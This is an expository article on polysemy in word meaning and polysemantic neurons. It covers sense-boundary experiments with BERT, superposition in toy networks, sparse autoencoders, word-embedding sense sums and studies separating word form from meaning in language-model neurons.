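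Trott and Bergen designed two experiments to separate distance from sense boundaries. They used 104 ambiguous words, 30 of them homonyms and 74 polysemous according to dictionaries, and wrote four sentences for each word, two per sense. Participants read two sentences in a row, such as "They liked the marinated lamb" and "They liked the friendly lamb", and decided as quickly as possible whether each made sense. Some of the sentences were nonsensical. To measure the distance between two uses of a word, Trott and Bergen ran the sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model that produces a list of numbers for each word in its context. A larger angle between the two lists meant a larger distance.

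In the first experiment, 180 students responded correctly to 89.3% of second sentences that kept the same sense and 79.9% of those that changed it. Their correct responses took 1,068 milliseconds on average when the sense stayed the same and 1,159 when it changed. The boundary between senses still predicted both accuracy and speed after Trott and Bergen took distance into account (p < 0.001 for each). Distance predicted speed but not accuracy after they took the boundary into account. A second experiment, with 187 students, gave the same pattern.

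Neither of the simpler theories fits these results. If people only had a list of separate senses, distance should have no effect beyond whether the sense changed. If they only had a continuous space, crossing a sense boundary should have no effect beyond distance. Trott and Bergen conclude that people have a continuous space in which sense categories pull uses of the same sense together and push different senses apart. Differences within a sense still matter, since greater distance slowed people down even when both sentences used the word in the same sense.

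The argument depends on whether distances in BERT resemble distances in people's minds. If BERT's distances between senses are too small, a boundary between senses might appear to matter only because it corrects the error. Trott and Bergen tested this by adjusting the distances to match people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are. The original distances correlated with the ratings at 0.58. Stretching them at a cut-off point, without using dictionary senses, raised the correlation to at most 0.62, while using the dictionary's boundaries raised it to 0.77. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because they tried only two simple ways of stretching the distances, and a better model of word use might need no such correction.

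Even if the boundaries between senses are real, they don't require a separate unit or entry for each sense. An attractor network can represent meanings as overlapping patterns and still have boundaries, because two similar starting states on opposite sides of a basin's edge settle into different final states. So the results count against a purely continuous account of meaning, but coarse coding with competition could still be consistent with them.

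Trott and Bergen also found no sign that crossing a boundary is harder with homonyms than with polysemous words, once distance is taken into account. The two meanings of "bank" might then differ from the two senses of "chicken" only in being further apart. They are cautious about this because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and results for the two kinds of word do differ in other tasks.

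## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The designers of some 1980s networks chose unrelated things for a single unit to respond to, but the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars must have come to do so through training. The network may represent more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share a neuron. Two features may also end up on the same neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Or the features may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same network.

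### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can occur in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction along which the network stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. Training also adjusts the constants in b. Each artificial feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of the weighted squared errors Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

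Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. Any further feature would overlap with the others, and the errors would always outweigh the gain. With the ReLU, the network does the same if the features are present most of the time, but as they become rarer, it starts to store extra features in overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, works through the smallest case, in which a single number has to store two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. One option is to store the first feature and treat the second as always absent, which is wrong with probability p. The other is to store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, a negative h means that the second is, and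 ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover them. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and both seem absent. The expected number of errors is 2p², which is less than p whenever p is below one half. If each feature is present 5% of the time, storing the difference reduces the expected number of errors from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout can never account for more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

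### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time. In the best solution, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, 72° apart. In the table, every direction has length 1 and feature A lies on the first axis. A reading is the value the network computes for a feature before adding the constant and applying the ReLU.

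| Feature | Direction | First coordinate | Reading when A and C are both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, h is (1, 0), so the reading for each feature equals the first coordinate of its direction. The reading for A is 1, which is correct. The readings for C and D are −0.81, which the ReLU turns into 0. The readings for B and E are 0.31 but should be 0. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove those errors, but it would also reduce the reading for A to 0.69. The trained networks had a slightly negative constant and slightly longer directions to compensate.

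When A and C are present together, the sum of their directions points exactly in B's direction. B then gets the strongest reading even though it is absent, much like the ghosts in coarse-coded memories. If each feature is present 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more of the five, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives each feature in such a network a "capacity" between 0 and 1, and these capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. If all directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. For A, that sum is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), or about 2.5, so each feature in the pentagon gets two-fifths of a dimension.

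Two dimensions have room for few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. A large layer could therefore store many more features than it has neurons with little interference, as long as few features are active at once.

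### From coordinates to neurons

If we apply a ReLU to the first coordinate of the pentagon, we get a unit that responds to three features, with outputs of 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and 0 for C and D. But the coordinates of h in this first model are not yet neurons, because the pentagon can have any orientation relative to the axes. If we rotate it by 18°, the same unit responds only to A (0.95) and E (0.59). The original network behaves identically after the rotation, because its output depends on W only through WᵀW, which rotation leaves unchanged.

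Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second version with a nonlinearity on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The hidden coordinates are now real neurons, and some of them turn out to be polysemantic. With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, the result depended on how often the features were present:

- At 50% or more, each neuron represented a single feature.
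- Between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features kept a neuron each, and the next three shared the other two neurons.
- Between 5% and 8%, the five neurons stored eight features, and all of them were polysemantic.
- At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

In the second case, one feature turns on both neurons, another turns on only the first, and the third turns on only the second. Each neuron responds to two features, but the pattern still identifies which of the three is present. In the last case, five neurons form exactly ten pairs. If every feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features.

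These are the best of 1,000 trained networks at each setting, so they don't show what training usually finds, although the typical solutions were often similar. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help with this task, because the network only has to reproduce its input, whereas neurons in a language model compute something new. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. When the features were sparse, they did share neurons.

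How readily this happens in other tasks is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In an early version, the neurons seemed to handle more than 50 features, but the advantage disappeared once other researchers removed an unintended mixing of the inputs from the task. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that networks trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Sparse features and too few neurons were therefore not enough to produce sharing in this task, and the training objective also mattered.

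### Sharing without a shortage

Neurons can also become polysemantic when the network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) attributes this to the random initial weights. An earlier post on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a toy network similar to Elhage and colleagues' first one, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. This penalty is lowest when each feature uses a single neuron, so it creates a privileged basis even though the hidden layer has no nonlinearity.

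At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight on every unit. Larger weights grow faster, while the penalty pulls all weights towards zero at the same rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the others shrink to zero, until each feature has a weight on only one unit, usually the one where its initial weight was largest. With m units, the probability that two features have their largest initial weights on the same unit is 1/m.

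What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, the features interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the unit. If they are opposite, one feature makes the unit's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU on the output can then separate them, so training leaves both features on the unit.

With n features and m units, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the coincidences involve opposite signs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) shared units. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units with 256 units and four with 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly agreed with the formula. Sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features, which is about 65,000 here.

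This shows that a shortage isn't necessary, but the toy network is never given two features at once. If it were, two equally strong features on a shared unit would cancel out. A commenter on the post predicted that such inputs would make sharing much rarer. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this should be tested. According to the post, this kind of penalty is also not very common. The shared units also activate positively for one feature and negatively for the other, whereas the cat-and-car neuron activates positively for both.

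Features can also fail to line up with neurons without this kind of accident. Suppose a network stores two features along the axes of two neurons, and we rotate both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout can recover both features exactly, but the second neuron now responds to either feature. Bereska and Gavves point out that this kind of mismatch makes neurons polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features.

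### Why superposition and polysemanticity are different claims

Polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes because it describes how a neuron responds, while superposition concerns the directions of features, so rotating the axes doesn't affect it. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one accurately enough. This can happen even where there are no neurons, as in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes between the layers of a transformer.

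If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature has its own direction, the features can't all have a neuron to themselves. The reverse inference fails, because a neuron with several triggers may belong to a layer with plenty of room. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) accordingly describes superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models. A list of a neuron's triggers can't settle this. It would take evidence that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has dimensions. (Some triggers may also have nothing in common but their spelling, a possibility that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) investigates.)

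The way to get rid of polysemantic neurons depends on what causes them. If features share neurons because there are too few, adding neurons until there is one for each feature could remove the need to share. That would not be enough if features share neurons by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests handling accidental sharing by copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then specialise in one feature, but the post offers this only as an idea.

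### How superposition differs from coarse coding

Superposition closely resembles coarse coding. Both spread an item over several units, and both work only if few items are present at once. Shi and colleagues' result for superposition also has the same form as Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for memories. To recover k active features out of d possible ones, a layer needs on the order of k·log(d/k) dimensions, if its directions are suitable (random ones can be) and the decoder searches for a sparse solution. If one fixed linear map has to recover all of them, the layer needs nearly k² dimensions.

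Hinton's square and superposition differ in which items share units. In Hinton's square, neighbouring positions share units, which is useful because they should usually have similar effects. In superposition, two unrelated features can overlap. This causes errors, but they matter little if the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by controlling which features occurred together in networks that represented four features in two dimensions. When the features came in pairs that always appeared together, the networks placed the features in each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. When the features in a pair never appeared together, the networks placed them in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. A larger network represented two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features in each set always appeared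 together. The features within each set were almost perpendicular to each other, so nearly all of the overlap was between features from different sets.

These experiments show which directions overlap but not which features activate the same neuron, so we can't conclude from them that a neuron will respond to features that rarely occur together. The networks had no nonlinearity on the hidden layer, and two opposite directions can't both raise the activation of the same unit.

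The contrast with coarse coding is also less sharp in some cases. Two nearby positions of a single dot are similar and never occur together, so they could share units under either account. Overlap between features can also be useful. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and co-authors in which features that tend to occur together help to restore one another, and the networks arrange them in clusters. This is closer to Hinton's picture, in which related items share units because sharing is useful.

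### Composition and superposition

The term "distributed representation" causes part of the confusion because it covers two strategies. Chris Olah separates them in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), using an example of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. In a local code, each combination has its own unit, such as one for green squares. In a compositional code, one unit stands for green and another for square, and both are on for a green square. In a dense code, each combination has an arbitrary pattern over all the units.

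The compositional code is distributed, but every unit has a one-word label, and a network can apply what it has learned about green to any green shape. The dense code uses superposition, which lets it represent many more unrelated items than it has units. However, its units have no simple labels, and a linear readout generally can't pick out everything that is green.

Olah argues that these strategies compete for the same patterns. Four on-off units have 16 patterns, which can represent either four features that occur in any combination or 16 items that occur one at a time. Representing 16 features that combine freely would take 65,536 patterns. A network can use both strategies if only a few features are present at once, because the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features. In Thorpe's mixed code, for example, units A and B together represent green, while D and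 E together represent square. Each of these units responds to several colours or several shapes, but green and square still combine as independent features.

Coarse coding can use either composition or superposition. Hinton's units for birds and for egg-laying things are compositional, since each stands for a property that can combine with others. The units in DCPS use random sets of letters, which is closer to superposition.

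### Reading features along learned directions

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, it makes more sense to label the directions than the neurons. We can read these directions from W in a toy model, but nobody knows them in advance for a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find them from the activations alone. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

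Researchers first run a lot of text through the language model and record the activation vectors a of one layer. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a longer list f, the sparse code, which has one number for each candidate feature:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector. Each column of its weight matrix is a learned direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the matching number in f and adds up the results:

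â = W_d f + b_d

In the basic design, training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss with two terms:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the sum of the numbers in the code, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

We can see what the penalty does in the pentagon. When only B is present, the activation vector is (0.31, 0.95). An SAE whose directions lie along the two axes can rebuild this vector with the code values 0.31 and 0.95, which add up to 1.26. An SAE that has learned B's own direction can rebuild it with a single value of 1. Both are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. (The directions need a fixed length, or else the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the code values smaller.)

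According to Shi and colleagues, the method assumes that each feature is a single direction within one layer and that few features are active at once. Even if these assumptions hold, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the SAE has found the features the model uses. In one analysis they cite, SAEs with the lowest possible loss recovered the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. Determining whether the learned features have single meanings requires separate tests.

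An SAE also can't show by itself why the neurons were polysemantic. It can learn directions that overlap because there are more features than neurons, and it can also learn perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

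## Word polysemy and neuron polysemanticity compared

"Polysemy" and "polysemanticity" come from the same Greek roots, meaning "many" and "sign", but the things they describe differ in several ways.

| | Word with several senses | Neuron with several triggers |
|---|---|---|
| What has the meanings | A word form that many speakers share | One unit in one network |
| Are they related? | Yes in polysemy, no in homonymy | They seem not to be |
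| What fixes them | Convention among speakers | Training, and sometimes random starting weights |
| What resolves them | The rest of the sentence | The other active neurons |
| Who has to resolve them | The listener or reader | Mainly the researcher who wants a label |

Related senses often follow patterns. Haber and Poesio describe polysemy as regular if several words alternate in the same way: "chicken" and "rabbit" can mean an animal or its meat, and "beer" and "bottle" can mean a container or its contents. They cite evidence that 27 cases of English polysemy also occur in 14 languages. Because the animal/meat pattern is regular, someone who has never heard "ostrich" used for a meat will understand it immediately. The cat-and-car neuron seems to follow no such pattern, so it gives us no reason to expect another neuron that responds to dogs and buses.

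Relatedness is a matter of degree, though, and judgments of it can depend on the judge's language. English has one verb, "know", where German has "wissen" for facts and "kennen" for people and places. A neuron that responded to both senses might seem to have one trigger to an English speaker and two to a German speaker.

Words and neurons also get their meanings in different ways. "Bank" means a lender because English speakers use it that way, and anyone who used it to mean a violin would be misunderstood. A neuron's meanings don't need to match anything outside its network. If the toy network in *Incidental polysemanticity* were trained again from different starting weights, different features could end up sharing a neuron, and the network could work just as well. Later layers can still use such a neuron because training adjusts their weights at the same time.

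The biggest difference is in who has to deal with the ambiguity. A person who hears "bank" usually has to settle on one meaning. The later layers of a network receive the whole pattern of activations, so they may never need to work out what one neuron's activation stands for. The researcher has that problem, because labelling a neuron on its own is like defining a word without its sentence. (The network can still make mistakes if too many overlapping features are active at once, as in the pentagon. But several features can be active at once, while a word is normally used in one sense at a time.)

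Some learned features may be closer to words in this respect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied pairs of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that seemed to track different topics in different texts. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature of a pair, then used a second model to judge whether the continuation fitted that feature or its partner. For the 11 most successful pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the judge had examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These features might therefore work like "she" or "here", whose reference depends on context. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that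 the features could instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

### A word's vector as a sum of its senses

Polysemy and superposition come together in word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors of its senses. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times in a text collection, then

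v ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v₂.

Here, v₁ and v₂ are the vectors that the senses would have if someone had labeled every occurrence of the word with its sense and trained a separate vector for each sense.

The derivation starts from a simple model of text in which each short passage has a topic vector c, and a word with vector v appears with probability proportional to exp(c·v). In this model, we can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The contexts of "bank" are a mixture of the contexts of its two senses, so their average is the average of each sense's contexts, weighted by how often that sense occurs. A linear transformation preserves weighted averages, so the vector for "bank" is the same weighted average of the vectors its two senses would have as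 separate words.

Suppose that 80% of the uses of "bank" concern lenders and the rest concern riversides, and that the two sense vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The word's vector is (0.8, 0.2). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The word's vector has a similarity of 0.97 with the lender sense but only 0.24 with the riverside sense, so a rare sense can be hard to find even though it is part of the sum.

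Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificial ambiguous words. They chose pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the invented word. They already had vectors for the original words, so they could use the formula to predict the new vector. With ten pairs, the trained and predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Even when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it was at least 0.75.

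For real words, they estimated the sense vectors from the definitions and examples in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, which is high compared with the cosine of about 0.1 that a random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have with the nearest combination of three others. But a word's vector can be close to a combination of its sense vectors whose weights differ from those the formula predicts, so the artificial words are a better test of the weights.

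Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover word senses without a dictionary. They looked for about 2,000 directions such that each word's 300-dimensional vector was approximately a sum of at most five of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does much the same for a network's activations. For "tie", their method found one direction near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third near "wires" and "cables". It also found one near "soprano" and "baritone", which looks like a mistake. They report that the last one or two directions found for a word are often mistakes.

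They also gave the method a word and 20 candidate senses, some belonging to the word and some to other words. When it chose four candidates, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well on the same test.

In this work, a word with several senses corresponds to a whole vector rather than to a neuron. Its senses are directions, which need not line up with any of the 300 coordinates. The fixed vector for "bank" is a sum of senses that rarely occur together, whereas a network's activations on one input sum the features present in that input. A transformer starts from a fixed vector for each word or word fragment and adjusts it using the surrounding text, so its later activations could separate the senses, but whether its neurons do so has to be tested.

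### Four kinds of neuron

We can separate ambiguity in words from ambiguity in neurons by imagining four neurons:

| The neuron responds to | Label by word form | Label by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" in both senses | the word "bank" | lender; riverside |
| "bank" only for a lender | "bank", in some sentences | lender |
| "violin" and "Tuesday" | "violin"; "Tuesday" | instrument; day |
| "sofa" and "couch" | "sofa"; "couch" | long padded seat |

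A neuron can be polysemantic even when the words it responds to are not polysemous. For example, a neuron that responds to both "violin" and "Tuesday" has two meanings, but they don't come from ambiguity in either word. A polysemous word can also activate a neuron that has only one meaning, such as one that responds to "bank" only when it means a lender.

A researcher who saw a neuron respond to "bank" in text about both money and rivers might think it had unrelated meanings, like a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, though it may only be detecting the word. A neuron that responds to both "sofa" and "couch" needs two labels if we count words but only one if we count meanings.

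To tell these neurons apart, researchers need to vary the word and its meaning independently. A neuron that detects the form "bank" should respond to "bank" in any sense, but not to synonyms such as "lender". A neuron that detects lenders should respond to those synonyms, and to "bank" only when it means a lender.

### Does form or meaning produce more overlap?

Ait Hou and Hwa did this for whole layers of neurons in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a preprint from April 2026. They compared pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design:

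| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for a lender, twice | "bank" for a lender and a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

The main experiment used 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs) from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose two senses of each word, with an average of about ten sentences per sense. They ran the sentences through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the chosen word, and calculated the cosine similarity for each pair.

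Similarity was highest between sentences that used the same word in the same sense, followed by the same word in different senses, then synonyms, then unrelated words. Sharing a word form increased similarity more than sharing a meaning did. This difference appeared at every layer in a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, which used 20 nouns and three models.

They summarise the effect with a ratio, R_lex, which depends on how far the similarity for the same word in different senses exceeds the similarity for synonyms. It is negative if synonyms overlap more. They also give a version that doesn't use synonyms:

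(M_diff − M_unrel) / (M_same − M_unrel)

Here, M_same is the average similarity between uses of the same word in the same sense, M_diff is the average for the same word in different senses, and M_unrel is the average for unrelated words. If these were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio would be 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Uses of a word in different senses would then have three-quarters as much extra similarity, relative to unrelated words, as uses in the same sense. This version gave similar trends across layers.

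The main R_lex falls considerably after the first layer:

| Model | Token embeddings | First MLP layer | Lowest layer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The column for token embeddings shows the ratio before the network has processed the word. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first MLP layer exceeds this baseline in every model that reads text from left to right, and conclude that these networks amplify the effect of form. But the increase is small in most of them and doesn't last. In GPT-2, the ratio falls to 0.63 by the second layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which can use words on both sides, even the first layer is below the baseline. Overall, the layers seem to reduce the influence of form, although they never remove it completely.

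Other work also finds that the influence of form persists. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) reports that the identity of a word is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning, then checked whether the paraphrase was closer to the original. Similar wording caused errors at every depth, even in models trained to compare meanings, and especially when sentences differed only in attributes such as colour or in how the objects were related.

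We can't tell from these results how much of the overlap at "bank" comes from neurons that respond to the word regardless of its meaning, because the experiment favours form over meaning. It measures activations at the ambiguous word, where the network starts from the same vector in both sentences. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its activations at "bank" can't depend on later words. If a sentence begins "The bank of the river", GPT-2 has processed only "The bank" at that point, and its activations can't reflect which sense is meant. This might partly explain why BERT's lowest value is below GPT-2's.

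The senses may also be related, even though Ait Hou and Hwa excluded sense pairs that were close together in WordNet's hierarchy of categories. The bird and the meat called "chicken", for example, are related but fall under different categories, animals and food. Haber and Poesio note that WordNet doesn't distinguish polysemy from homonymy. Some of the overlap that the experiment attributes to form could therefore come from shared meaning. Comparing the results for homonyms and polysemous words would help to settle this.

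Cosine similarity might also miss differences that matter to the network. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far apart three left-to-right models place two uses of a word. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance for homonyms rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle and then fell to 0.17, but the predictions read from each layer kept diverging through the last layer. Words with related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, followed almost the same pattern.

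Scott and colleagues also swapped the activations at the word between the two contexts. Swaps in late layers transferred 93% to 97% of the ten most likely next words. They take this as evidence that the late activations still distinguish the senses. But if they read the predictions at the same position, a swap in the last layer would succeed regardless, because the model computes its prediction from the vector there. The next words can also differ because the preceding words differ, even if the model hasn't identified a sense. The swaps do still show that two vectors can become more similar by cosine while leading to very different predictions, so high similarity in late layers is weak evidence that a network has failed to separate two senses.

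### Neurons that separate senses

Ait Hou and Hwa also examined single neurons. They measured how well each neuron separated two senses of a word by taking the difference between its average activations for the two senses and dividing it by the typical spread within a sense:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s

Neurons with a sense selectivity index (SSI) above 2 counted as sense-selective, and those below 0.5 as sense-blind. In the four smaller models with figures reported for each layer, 0.5% to 0.9% of neurons were sense-selective. In GPT-2, this was about 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The highest reported figure is 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

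These figures don't mean that only 1% of neurons carry information about sense. If activations have a bell-shaped distribution and the two senses are equally common, a neuron with an SSI of 2 identifies the sense correctly 84% of the time on its own, and a neuron with an SSI of 0.5 does so 60% of the time. Sixteen independent neurons with an SSI of 0.5 would together separate the senses as well as one neuron with an SSI of 2.

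Some words had only five sentences per sense, and for those words some of the apparently selective neurons might well be noise. Assuming bell-shaped distributions again, about 1.3% of neurons with no real difference between senses would exceed 2 by chance, which is more than the share of sense-selective neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa found on average. With ten sentences per sense, only about 0.03% would do so by chance.

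To test the classification, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons. The probes were correct 91.1% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind ones. The result for random neurons suggests that information about sense is spread well beyond the sense-selective neurons.

The 41.9% is odd because guessing between two senses should be right about half the time. A lower score can occur if researchers use the same sentences to choose neurons and to test the probe. A neuron is sense-blind if its average activation is almost equal for the two senses. If we hold out a sentence with a high activation, the average for its sense drops below the average for the other sense. The held-out sentence is then closer to the other sense's average, so the probe misclassifies it. This doesn't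 prove that Ait Hou and Hwa reused their sentences, but if they did, the 91.1% is also too high.

The results from switching neurons off (ablation) are less exposed to this problem, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured accuracy on held-out sentences. They checked whether GPT-2 gave higher probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" for a lender or "shore" for a riverside. It did so 73% of the time. Switching off the sense-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while switching off the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. For "bank", switching off neurons selective for the lender sense made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences about lenders but didn't affect its predictions for sentences about rivers. Prediction in general changed little, which isn't surprising given that only about 150 neurons were involved.

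They also looked for a small set of directions in activation space that carries the effect of word form. In GPT-2, removing 20 directions reduced the average R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 made it negative. They report that filtering out these directions improved the identification of word senses and made edits to a model's stored facts more selective.

However, some of the numbers for this experiment are inconsistent. The similarity gap between same-word pairs with different senses and synonym pairs was 0.119 before any directions were removed and −0.028 after 50 were. Yet Ait Hou and Hwa report that similarity rose by 0.031 for the same-word pairs and fell by 0.116 for synonyms, which would widen the gap to 0.266. Reversing both signs gives exactly −0.028, so this may just be a presentation error, but it needs correcting before anyone relies on the result.

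### Autoencoder features that combine senses

SAE features should distinguish word senses better than neurons do if each feature corresponds to a single meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) proposes using ambiguous words to evaluate SAEs. Ait Hou and Hwa applied their own measure to SAEs and found that 18% to 36% of the features active for a word were sense-blind. They counted a feature as active if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense, and as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its activation differed little between them.

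In GPT-2, a larger dictionary made little difference. Averaged over the five layers tested, the share was about 26% with 32,000 features and 28% with 128,000. A shortage of features is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

But a sense-blind feature could detect the word itself, as the first of our four neurons does, or something else that both sentences share, rather than combine two senses. The clearest example of the latter is feature 5132, which Ait Hou and Hwa found to be sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words. It fires on 47.5% of inputs, so it can't be detecting just one word form.

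Sun and colleagues offer several other explanations for features like this. Among features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, they found some that track position in a sentence or text, some related to part of speech, and some that affect how certain the model is about the next word. All the words in the main experiment were nouns or verbs, so a feature for nouns, verbs, or content words in general would seem not to distinguish between the senses of hundreds of them. Such a feature would have a single, very broad label, and it wouldn't show whether the network confuses the two meanings of a word like "bank".

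### How many polysemantic neurons does this explain?

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that a substantial part of what current measures count as polysemanticity comes from word form rather than superposition. They put the share at 57% but acknowledge that this figure applies only to polysemous inputs. Their corrected measure, which requires sense labels, reclassifies only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that the usual measure flags as polysemantic.

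The smaller figures are more relevant to the cat-and-car neuron. Word form can explain why a neuron in a language model responds to both meanings of "bank", and researchers should rule it out before they attribute such a neuron to superposition. It can't explain a neuron that responds to "violin" and "Tuesday", or one in an image model, which doesn't take words as input. It also leaves about nine in ten of the flagged neurons unexplained.

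## What would count as a neuron having one meaning

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because they respond to a word that has several senses. Whether the others have several meanings depends on what counts as one meaning. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, but they acknowledge that whether a neuron fits this definition depends on what we are willing to count as one feature.

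*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, identifies five criteria that researchers use:

- The neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in words fits its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- It has no smaller components.

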